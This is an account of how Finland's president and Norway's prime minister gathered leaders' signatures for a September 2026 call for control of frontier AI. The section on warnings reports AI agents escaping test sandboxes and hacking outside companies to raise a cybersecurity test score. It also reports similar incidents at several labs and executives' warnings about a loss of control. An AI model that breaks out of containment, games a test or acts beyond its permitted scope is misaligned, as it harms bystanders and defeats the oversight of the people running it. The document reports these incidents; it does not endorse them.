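# How Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre assembled the twenty-country AI statement of September 2026

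## Who Stubb and Støre are, and where AI diplomacy stood by summer 2026

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published a short statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call). In it 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, ask for mandatory testing of the most powerful AI systems before release, and ask UN members to explore creating an international institution for them. The announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), credits the appeal to the two men jointly. Statements like this usually come out of a summit or an international organisation, after officials have worked on the wording. Stubb and Støre, who both lead small states, instead recruited the other leaders within weeks, reportedly in large part by personal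 message. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not those of the United States or China.

### The two initiators

Stubb became president in March 2024. He had been foreign minister from 2008 to 2011 and prime minister in 2014–15. Immediately before his presidency, he was a professor in Florence, where he directed a school of transnational governance.

The Finnish president leads foreign policy "in co-operation with the Government", as the office of the President of the Republic of Finland puts it. This means that he takes all significant decisions together with ministers and that Parliament must confirm any international obligation Finland enters into. For smaller steps, such as speeches, letters and invitations, the office's procedural guide, *Decision making*, says that informal talks with the prime minister or another minister can be enough. Stubb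 could therefore sound out a foreign colleague about a joint text fairly freely, but he could not bind Finland by doing so. Petteri Orpo, who heads the government as prime minister, also put his name to the Call, which fits this sharing of power.

Støre heads his government, so he has no such division to manage. Article 26 of the constitution, in the Constitute Project's English text *Norway 1814 (rev. 2014)*, gives the King the power to conclude treaties and send envoys, but in practice the government does this in his name. Treaties on matters of special importance, and any that require a new law, do not bind Norway until the parliament, the Storting, consents. The article sets no similar condition for a prime minister to make a joint statement with other leaders.

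He has worked largely in international organisations and diplomacy. The Norwegian Government's *Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre* lists two years as chief of staff to Gro Harlem Brundtland at the World Health Organization, two as secretary general of the Norwegian Red Cross, and seven as foreign minister, from 2005 to 2012. For about three of those seven years, Stubb was foreign minister of neighbouring Finland. Støre has been prime minister since October 2021.

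The AI statement drew on a working relationship that Stubb and Støre already had over Ukraine. In an AFP interview on 15 September 2026, reported in Lrytas' *Suomijos prezidentas prabilo apie D. Trumpą ir Rusiją* (2026), Stubb said that he and Støre cooperated closely in a kind of back office on Ukraine and had active channels to the American negotiators. In late October the two telephoned Vladimir Putin together, as NV's *Nordic call to Putin highlights Europe's fractured front on Russia* (2026) recounts.

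Stubb is best known abroad for his contact with Donald Trump. In Firstpost's *President Stubb says 'it started with golf'*, he told an interviewer that their working relationship began with golf. By November 2025, the Associated Press was describing him as one of the key European go-betweens for Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in a report published by PBS News as *Finland's president warns no ceasefire likely soon in Ukraine* (2025).

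In the AFP interview, Stubb called his relationship with Trump very pragmatic, declined to overstate his own role, and said that Trump essentially does what he wants. For example, Google had just announced at least €13 billion of AI-related investment in Finland, and the day before the interview Trump attacked the plan on social media and said he wanted the company to think again. Stubb had access to Trump and expected to meet him in New York the following week, but there is little reason to think he could have brought Washington into an AI statement by asking.

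He seems to have had an easier time with other leaders. In Brookings' *Rebalancing World Order in an Age of Fragmentation* (2026), the transcript of a public conversation in Washington in April, he says that someone from a small country does not telephone Gulf leaders to give advice. He asks, "how are you doing? And what can I do?" The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates later signed the Call, which suggests that communication was open but doesn't show how they came to join.

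In the same conversation, Stubb described Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, as a very good friend and said the two were drafting some language together about the world order. But Carney thought the old order had ruptured and looked to middle powers, meaning states below the great powers that can still achieve something together, while Stubb thought the order was in transition and wanted to give the Global South more power inside the existing multilateral system. The Call combines elements of both approaches, since a group of middle powers wrote it and it addresses its largest request to UN members.

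### What a leaders' joint statement is

A joint statement of this kind sets out what several heads of state or government, or their ministers, want and sometimes what they intend to do. They publish it under their own names, and it creates no legal duty. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has no clause on ratification, entry into force or enforcement. Its only procedural line is a note that leaders of other countries may still endorse it.

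A treaty, by contrast, binds the states that join it, and Finland and Norway would have had to put an important one through parliament. UN member states adopt a General Assembly resolution together, as an organ of the UN, after a negotiation open to all 193 of them. Such resolutions are mostly recommendations to governments, but the Assembly can also use them to set up new bodies and give them mandates.

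The advantage of the joint statement is speed, because nobody outside the group has a veto and a leader who dislikes the text can stay off the list. Stubb knew the format well. At Brookings he mentioned a declaration on the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz that Finland had signed with 31 countries a couple of weeks earlier, and a second one, with 16 or 17 countries, from the week before.

Signing a non-binding text, however, commits a leader to very little. Whether the text matters depends on what its signatories do next, which varies a good deal. The United States launched Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, with a non-binding declaration in December 2025. By July 2026 the State Department had added a funding programme, with planned agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The Call came with no funding or secretariat.

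### Why frontier models had become a matter for leaders

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Very few organisations can build frontier models, and most of those are in the United States and China. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to a UN scientific report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

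Two American decisions in June 2026 mattered to the governments in that tenth. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which AI developers may voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement. Then on 12 June his administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models of the American company Anthropic, because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide to comply. Governments elsewhere had no say in how American companies tested these systems, and they now had evidence that a decision in Washington could take the systems away overnight.

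John Kirton, of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, expected two shocks to push the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, towards a common approach. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), he wrote that the release of Mythos had shocked the group's leaders by exposing how weak their cyber defences were, and that the American restrictions had been a second shock.

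### The talks at Évian

He was referring to a lunch on 17 June, the last day of the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains in France, where about a dozen technology executives met the leaders. Two people with knowledge of the discussion told the broadcaster CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. One of these sources and a third person said Carney agreed that the United States could lead it.

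That is weak evidence about Carney, since all the sources were anonymous and his office did not immediately respond. There is some support on the record from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. He said after the lunch that the non-American leaders had accepted that the US could lead on standards, and in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* he described a forum in which democratic countries would work on them together. But Lehane was speaking for a company with a stake in the outcome, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked at the same lunch for an international forum to set globally accepted standards for testing.

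The proposal was attractive because the government with authority over most of the leading developers would take part. For a smaller country, it also had two weaknesses. Amodei's version included a trade in chips and critical components that left out China, so the coalition would deliberately exclude the second-largest developer of frontier models. The coalition would also depend on an administration that had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models five days earlier.

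Nothing binding came of the lunch. The leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, including one on protecting children online, but none mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own reporting scheme for AI developers. Trump said afterwards of AI that "we have to be very careful with it" and that America was ahead of China. Finland and Norway do not belong to the G7 and were not among the five partner countries that France involved, although Kenya was. Carney still signed the Call in September, despite his reported view in June. The two positions are compatible, since a club of democracies could write testing standards while UN members discussed a wider institution.

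### Geneva and Shanghai

All 193 UN member states met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The General Assembly had created the dialogue through resolution A/RES/79/325 to follow up on a promise in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system of AI governance. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

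Alongside the dialogue, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report. The panel has 40 members and two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It estimated that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, and found that reliable methods of control were lagging behind. It also said that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. That is a defensible choice for a scientific body, but it left governments to work out what to do.

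In the more than 1,500 written submissions that preceded the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups ranked safety first. A text about dangerous models would have to address the governments' priority to win broad support, and the Call does so by warning against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

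China was courting the same countries. Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference there in July 2026. Chinese officials presented it as a way to build up members' own AI capabilities, in contrast to an exclusive club. AI policy specialists at a closed meeting on 23 July were more sceptical, according to Tanner and colleagues. They noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and described the effort as more about optics than commitments. Several also worried that China's organisation and Pax Silica, which by then had 24 signatories, would split AI diplomacy into two camps. The remarks are anonymous, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them, but the membership figures support the concern about a split.

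### The opening in September

Many governments were worried about frontier models, but no forum was about to give them a common position. The US-led coalition was still an idea. The UN dialogue would not meet again until May 2027, and its mandate covered only that session. Joining an American or Chinese initiative also meant, to some extent, choosing a side.

Finland and Norway were reasonably placed to use the gap. Neither was competing to build the models, so a proposal from them did not look like a bid for leadership. Countries could also sign it without breaking with Washington. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan had all joined Pax Silica in June, and their leaders signed the Call. A larger power could have written much the same text but would probably have had more trouble persuading others that the text was only about AI.

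Each September, heads of state and government gather at the UN in New York for the high-level week, when they speak in the General Assembly's general debate and hold many private meetings. In 2026 the week was part of the Assembly's 81st session, UNGA81. The specialists who met in July doubted that the session would produce anything of substance on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on some specific issue. Stubb and Støre could time their statement to the week without relying on the Assembly, because they only needed other leaders to agree to a page of text before arriving in New York.

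## The warnings that led Støre to contact other leaders, early September 2026

Much of the pressure on governments to act came from inside the AI companies. Between late July and mid-September, several of them disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In the same period, more than a thousand AI workers asked for a way to control the pace of AI development, and three chief executives said publicly that development should slow. In an interview published on 16 September, Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that he was in contact with colleagues abroad because of the executives' warnings.

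### Models that broke out of their tests

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. They hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training.

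Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning not what the developers intended, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. UK government testers reported another incident.

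Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN's August article *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported Meta's case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The damage was small, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later conceded that nobody had been hurt in the OpenAI incident and that its economic cost was minimal. But the incidents involved several companies with separate teams and tests, so it is hard to blame the pattern on one careless developer. The affected organisations also had no part in the tests. That matters to a country like Norway, which has no frontier developer to supervise but plenty of systems that a model could break into. The Call later asked governments to set up a way to share information about serious safety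 incidents.

### What the AI workers asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and soon passed 1,200. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time", they wrote, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

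They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those technical and political tools. As The Decoder put it, they wanted the ability to hit the brakes if needed, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Norwegian news coverage did not make this distinction. On 12 September, in a story Teknisk Ukeblad published as *KI-topp dypt bekymret*, NTB said the workers' statement had the same message as Amodei's later call for a slowdown. Four days later, in its article with Støre's interview, NTB described the statement as an appeal to slow the rapid development of AI. A Norwegian politician who followed the story through NTB would have thought the workers had asked for more than they had.

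The mild wording probably explains some of the support. Fortune (2026) called the text careful and slightly vague, and suggested its drafters may have had the political climate in mind. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few published rules. After the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, it had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The wording also let people with different views sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but wanted a plan in case it was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement understated the danger.

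A thousand signatories is also a small share of the workforce. Those listed on 28 July made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. But they included senior people such as Amodei, several of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so signing it was not a revolt against management. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development.

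### From a resignation to a public alarm

In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. The warnings then became more frequent and blunter. On 4 September the lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI called the models' behaviour "alarming" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged AI companies to work together to pace development, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

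Two days later, the writer Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted a statement by Pachocki that went well beyond the one he had signed in July. Pachocki believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, and he wanted governments around the world to make international coordination a top priority. The July statement had addressed only the US government, but the Norwegian or Finnish government could act on this new request.

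On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then agreed with him. Hubinger heads alignment stress-testing, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety methods. He wrote on X that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), citing the BBC, reported that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The journalist Ali (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem.

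Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, as Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, and his figure was about systems that do not exist yet. Some coverage left out this important qualification. The figure is also a judgement, and such forecasts have no track record. Still, he was well placed to know how good the company's safety methods were, and he was criticising his own employer. NTB quoted the figure in the article with Støre's interview, so the warning had reached the Norwegian debate.

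On Thursday 10 September Anthropic published a report on how people had used its models for weapons development, surveillance and fraud. NRK's *Anthropic-sjef vil ha lavere KI-tempo* (2026), a short item published two days later, mentioned the report but was mainly about the Anthropic chief's wish for slower AI development, the intervention that seems to have mattered most to Støre.

### What Amodei, Altman and Musk said

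In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI incident, in which a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable group with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months one might be able to take over the entire internet. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

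Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. He did not propose to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

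His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
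3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with close attention to verification.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The other two depended on competitors and governments, and Amodei acknowledged that some steps might be much harder than others. On the same day, Sarah Heck, the company's public policy chief, asked the US government for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. She also asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. The third step went further than the coalition of democracies that Amodei had promoted at Évian in June, but his company still wanted to hold China back while talking to it.

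Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give access to outside evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported no commitment from Musk and noted that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Many later accounts, including Støre's, speak of three executives warning about AI, but only Amodei offered a detailed plan.

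Trump rejected the concerns that same weekend. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, a Times of Israel article based on AFP and Reuters reports, said he blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated fears. He also said only China would gain from stricter rules, according to *FN-sjefen slår KI-alarm*, an NTB story in Digi.no. The heads of the leading American companies were now asking for government action that Trump did not want to take, which gave other governments a reason to act without waiting for him.

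### Whether the warnings served the companies

NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, covered Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. *KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga* (Kræmer and Rønning, 2026) reported on 13 September that Norwegian experts supported the executives' call. *KI-bransjens mektigste vil bremse utviklingen* (Mehammer, 2026) reported on 15 September that the Norwegian AI researcher Ishita Barua called the warnings fear rhetoric and saw reason to question the motives behind them. NRK also ran a story under a headline saying that doomsday prophecies benefit the AI companies.

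American critics argued that Anthropic had a commercial interest in a slowdown. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that it was preparing to go public while telling investors of a possible $30 trillion market. A company in that position might welcome a slowdown that preserved its lead, and investors can also take talk of world-changing danger as a sign that its product is powerful.

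Amodei had anticipated some of this, writing that Anthropic had long pressed for regulation despite accusations of hype and attempted regulatory capture. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, had answered the same charge against the workers' statement in July. He had signed the statement because he agreed with it, and he believed that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that some critics looked for hidden motives because taking the warning at face value would be disturbing.

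Sincerity is weak evidence, however, since people can honestly believe something that also benefits their employer. The incidents are better evidence because they affected outside companies. The criticism is stronger against the proposed remedies. A ban on chip exports would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and limits agreed among the leading companies could protect them from newcomers. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. That objection is, if anything, an argument for governments to take over the testing.

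### Støre's interview

Støre told NTB he found it very thought-provoking that the leaders of what he described as the three largest American AI companies were now warning about developments in their own businesses. If three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, he said, "we would have stepped in". Digi.no published the interview early on Wednesday 16 September as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

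The comparison answers the critics fairly well, because a government that heard such a thing from weapons manufacturers would want to inspect the factory even if it suspected them of advertising. But Støre overstated what the executives had said. Amodei feared a future loss of control if companies did not slow down, but he had not said that his own company was already losing it. Norway could also step in if the arms maker were Norwegian, but it has no such authority over Anthropic or OpenAI, which Støre himself stressed were large American companies.

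This may be why his response was diplomatic. He said he was now in close contact with colleagues in other countries "to see how we will respond politically". He added that the UN General Assembly was the following week and that "we are prepared to discuss this with colleagues when we get there". He also said the authorities at home had a particular responsibility for security and for protecting the digital systems behind important public functions.

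Støre was not opposed to AI. In the interview, he called it a fantastically useful tool for gathering information, which he used himself to work through large numbers of documents. The day before, at a Labour Party congress, he had talked about keeping AI mostly out of schools while still teaching children to understand it.

The interview shows that the contacts had begun by 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay and five days before the Call. It is useful evidence because Støre gave his reasons before there was a finished statement to explain. NTB wrote that the warnings had made him phone abroad, but it quoted him as mentioning only close contact. He did not name Stubb or any other leader, or mention a joint text. He may have chosen not to mention a draft, or there may not have been one yet.

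Stubb's involvement is harder to date. He told AFP on 15 September about his close cooperation with Støre, but the subject was Ukraine. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) quotes his comment in the press release of 21 September, which does not show when he became involved. He said that people could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thought cooperation was the best way forward. In the same coverage, Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that keeps them under control. This was closer to the executives' language of pacing than Stubb's comment, which put more weight on getting countries to work together.

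## How leaders were recruited by personal message, mid-September 2026

Over dinner in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, on 13 or 14 September, Stubb and Støre agreed to front a joint appeal. By Monday 21 September they had 20 more names. Nearly all the detail about the week in between comes from Støre, who spoke to NTB and The Wall Street Journal. The Journal's story opens with a single text message from Støre to Carney and Carney's reply, although its headline refers to a "group chat". NTB's account is mostly about phone calls.

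### The dinner in Rovaniemi

The leaders had come to Rovaniemi to discuss the Arctic. *Euroopan johtajia saapuu Rovaniemelle* (Katermaa, 2026) reported in August that Orpo had invited several EU leaders to a European Arctic Summit there on 13 and 14 September. *Støre heads to Rovaniemi for Arctic security talks* (Nilsen, 2026) reported that Støre was also invited, although Norway is not in the EU.

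*Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), NTB's launch-day story on Digi.no, reports that the idea of a joint appeal came up a week earlier at a dinner with European leaders, where Støre and Stubb agreed to front it. The story gives no exact date for the dinner. If it was on the summit's first evening, Amodei's essay on pacing had come out the day before, and AI would have been an easy subject to raise.

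The dinner helps to date Stubb's involvement. He and Støre had already had an agreement for two or three days when Støre told NTB, in the interview that Digi.no carried on 16 September, that he was in contact with colleagues abroad, though Støre didn't mention the agreement. Stubb was therefore a partner from the start rather than someone Støre recruited later.

It is unclear whose idea the statement was. NTB does not attribute it to anyone, and the Finnish president's office credits Stubb and Støre jointly. Another guest may have suggested it, and some of the European leaders may have promised their support at the table. NTB does not name the guests, so there is no way to tell how many of the European signatures came from conversations there.

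### Støre's message to Carney

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), the Journal's report of 23 September, opens with Støre texting Carney, an "increasingly familiar contact" on his phone. Støre hoped Carney would join an early-stage plan for a new framework to regulate AI. He said Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in."

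This is Støre's recollection. Carney's signature on the Call confirms that he agreed, but not how quickly or in what words. There is no particular reason to doubt the story, but politicians describing how they built a coalition tend to pick their best example, and other leaders may have taken days or needed several conversations.

It's also unclear what Carney was agreeing to. Zeff and colleagues call the plan "nascent" and do not mention a draft when describing the exchange. Ten minutes is enough time to read a two-page statement, but hardly enough for government officials to check its wording. Either Carney committed Canada to the idea and left the wording for later, or his staff already knew what was coming.

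Carney was probably one of the easiest leaders to persuade, because the Call proposes a standard-setting institution close to what he already wanted. At the G7 summit in June he had likened a possible forum on AI standards to the Financial Stability Board, according to OpenAI's Chris Lehane, quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. G20 leaders created that board in response to the Great Recession, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. Zeff and colleagues report that he has since proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

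Carney and Støre were also working together on other matters. In March Carney had become the first sitting Canadian prime minister to visit Norway since 1980, and in July he chose a submarine programme in which Norway is a partner, according to The Canadian Press in paNOW's *Carney touts ‘right partnerships’ in Arctic as he welcomes Norwegian PM* (2026). Carney's reply shows how fast a text message can work between two people who know each other and already agree, but it is little evidence of how Støre or Stubb won over the presidents of Kenya or Kazakhstan.

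### The lunch on Saint-Pierre and the meeting in Ottawa

The Journal does not date the text message, but reports that "around the same time" Carney was discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland. They met on Sunday 20 September, the day before the Call appeared, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's readout, *Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2026). Later that day Carney received Støre in Ottawa.

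Taken literally, this would mean that Støre texted Carney within hours of seeing him. He might have, because he needed an answer before Monday. But NTB reported that Støre was travelling to Canada that Sunday to discuss this matter with Carney, so Carney probably already knew of the plan.

The Journal also seems imprecise about timing elsewhere. It reports that Støre had "spent the day" in meetings with Carney when he spoke to its reporters from Ottawa, but if that day was the Sunday, Carney spent the middle of it with Macron. The message could therefore date from any time between the dinner in Rovaniemi and the meeting in Ottawa.

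The Saint-Pierre talks may have had little to do with the Call. AP's *Macron and Carney to hold talks* (2026) reports that Carney's office listed the subjects beforehand as aerospace, energy, critical minerals and advanced technologies such as quantum computing and supercomputing. Macron talked about securing more liquefied natural gas. In the readout's one short passage on AI, the two leaders build on the discussions at Évian and emphasise that leading AI nations such as Canada and France must collaborate. The readout mentions neither regulation nor the Call.

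Official readouts leave a lot out, so the two may well have discussed regulation over lunch, as the Journal reports. But the lunch is better evidence about French and Canadian plans than about how the Call gained its signatures. Macron was not among the launch signatories, and France was pursuing a similar aim through bodies where it has a seat and Norway does not. The French government was asking the UN Security Council to focus on AI and security. Støre told NTB that the G7, under French leadership, was working on ideas for taking the matter further, and that agreement there would bring in the United States.

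The Ottawa meeting was more directly connected to the AI statement, since Støre had travelled there partly to discuss AI. But AI was one item on a long agenda. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint statement by Prime Minister Carney and Prime Minister of Norway* (2026) begins with NATO, Ukraine, submarines and the Arctic, and at their news conference Carney and Støre answered questions about possible Russian sabotage. If Carney had already agreed, there may have been little left to settle.

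### Whether there was a group chat

There is little evidence that Stubb and Støre used a group chat, though they could have used one to circulate a draft and show hesitant leaders who had already joined.

The Journal's report opens with a scene involving two people. A line below the headline mentions "texts between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway", which could describe a three-way chat or several separate conversations. The line does not mention Stubb, and France did not sign at launch, so even if those three leaders shared a chat, that group did not produce the Call.

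Zeff and colleagues also cover more than the Call. They describe a club of Western presidents and prime ministers pushing for global controls on AI, and they include Carney's proposed body and the French request to the Security Council. The launch signatories were a different and more varied group, including Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan. "Group chat" may just have been a catchy label for leaders who often text one another.

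There is better evidence for a group chat among American state politicians. In Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), several members confirmed that Democratic state lawmakers had a private group called "Frontier AI Legislators" on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. They used it to share and adjust the language of bills and to compare notes on industry lobbying.

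Neither the Journal's opening scene nor NTB's story has any of these details about the Call. A shared chat may have existed, perhaps among some of the European leaders, but the firm evidence shows individuals contacting each other separately.

### A week of phone calls

NTB wrote of hectic phone calls with countries in every direction during the week after the dinner, to gather as much support as possible for the UN's high-level week. Besides Stubb, Støre and Orpo, 19 people signed in about seven days. Digi.no does not report how many leaders declined or failed to answer, so it is unclear whether most of the governments approached were willing to sign or wary.

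Støre also spoke to Guterres, the UN secretary-general, on about 18 or 19 September. Støre said Guterres welcomed the appeal, and he expected Guterres to make AI an important point in his speech to the General Assembly. Guterres's approval may have helped recruit governments that prefer to work through the UN, although Støre did not say he used it for this.

NTB does not say whether the two leaders, their aides, or diplomats in the foreign ministries made the calls, or how Stubb and Støre divided the countries between them. Støre clearly handled Carney. Stubb may have used his Gulf contacts to approach the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but that is a guess.

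Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates joined through their foreign ministers, while every other country on the list joined through its head of state or government. A leader who agreed by text message would normally put their own name to the statement, so foreign ministries probably handled at least these three countries. However, Stubb and Støre are both former foreign ministers and may have contacted the three ministers personally.

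### Who wrote the text

The Finnish announcement does not name a drafter, and neither do Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, who drew on the press release from Støre's office. Aides almost certainly did some of the work. NTB's story appeared at 17:41 Norwegian time on the Monday and the Finnish president's office posted the text 13 minutes later, which takes some planning between staff in two capitals. The PDF on the Norwegian government's website has "final" in its file name, so there were presumably earlier versions.

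On launch day, both initiators described the Call in stronger terms than its text supports. Støre told NTB that companies must have internal controls and be able to stop and warn about developments that could be dangerous. The Call asks companies for testing and independent evaluation but has no provision for stopping such developments. In the Finnish presidential release, Stubb encouraged UN members to act so that there would be international bodies able to set standards and follow up on verification, but the Call asks them only to "explore creating" an institution.

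Other leaders, or their officials, may have asked for milder wording, or the politicians may have simplified when they talked to the press. An earlier draft would settle the question. The Call also welcomes "recently launched initiatives" on frontier technologies without naming any. That sentence would have made it easier for a government with its own project to sign, and it looks like something added during consultation, but this too is speculation.

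There are also signs of haste. Støre told NTB he would not yet conclude whether the work should take place within the UN or more regionally, although the Call asks UN members for an institution. In the Norwegian press release, Stubb speaks of competing, cooperating or slowing down, but in Finnish the third option is to withdraw. The difference between the translations matters because whether to slow down was the main question in the AI debate that month. The leaders who signed had agreed on a direction, but much of the detail was still open.

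### What personal messages are good for

Personal contact made an already quick format quicker. If officials from 20 countries had negotiated the text line by line, they would probably have missed the high-level week. Also, once a leader has personally agreed to join, officials only need to work out how.

Stubb and Støre worked much more slowly on their 27 October phone call to Putin about Ukraine. They had considered it for months, according to Demokraatti's *Politico* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. Stubb said they had prepared the call with Ukraine and the United States. It followed a meeting in Oslo on 20 October that Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff and EU and NATO representatives attended, according to Demokraatti's *Stubb* (2026).

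The difference is probably due to the risks involved. A careless call to Putin might have weakened Ukraine's position before its talks with Russia in Abu Dhabi, so other governments had a strong claim to be consulted. Quick personal contacts suit a statement like the Call, which people can freely join or ignore. They would suit negotiations over an AI institution much less, because its rules would bind governments that weren't part of the conversation.

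Although the Putin call had been carefully prepared, the prime minister of Denmark, which had joined the Call a month earlier, criticised Finland and Norway for acting on their own. According to Lapin Kansa's *Presidentti Stubb* (2026), Stubb answered that they had informed the Nordic countries and other key allies in advance. Earlier reports had claimed that Putin lectured Stubb and Støre on Slavic history and the root causes of the war, but Støre denied this to Politico.

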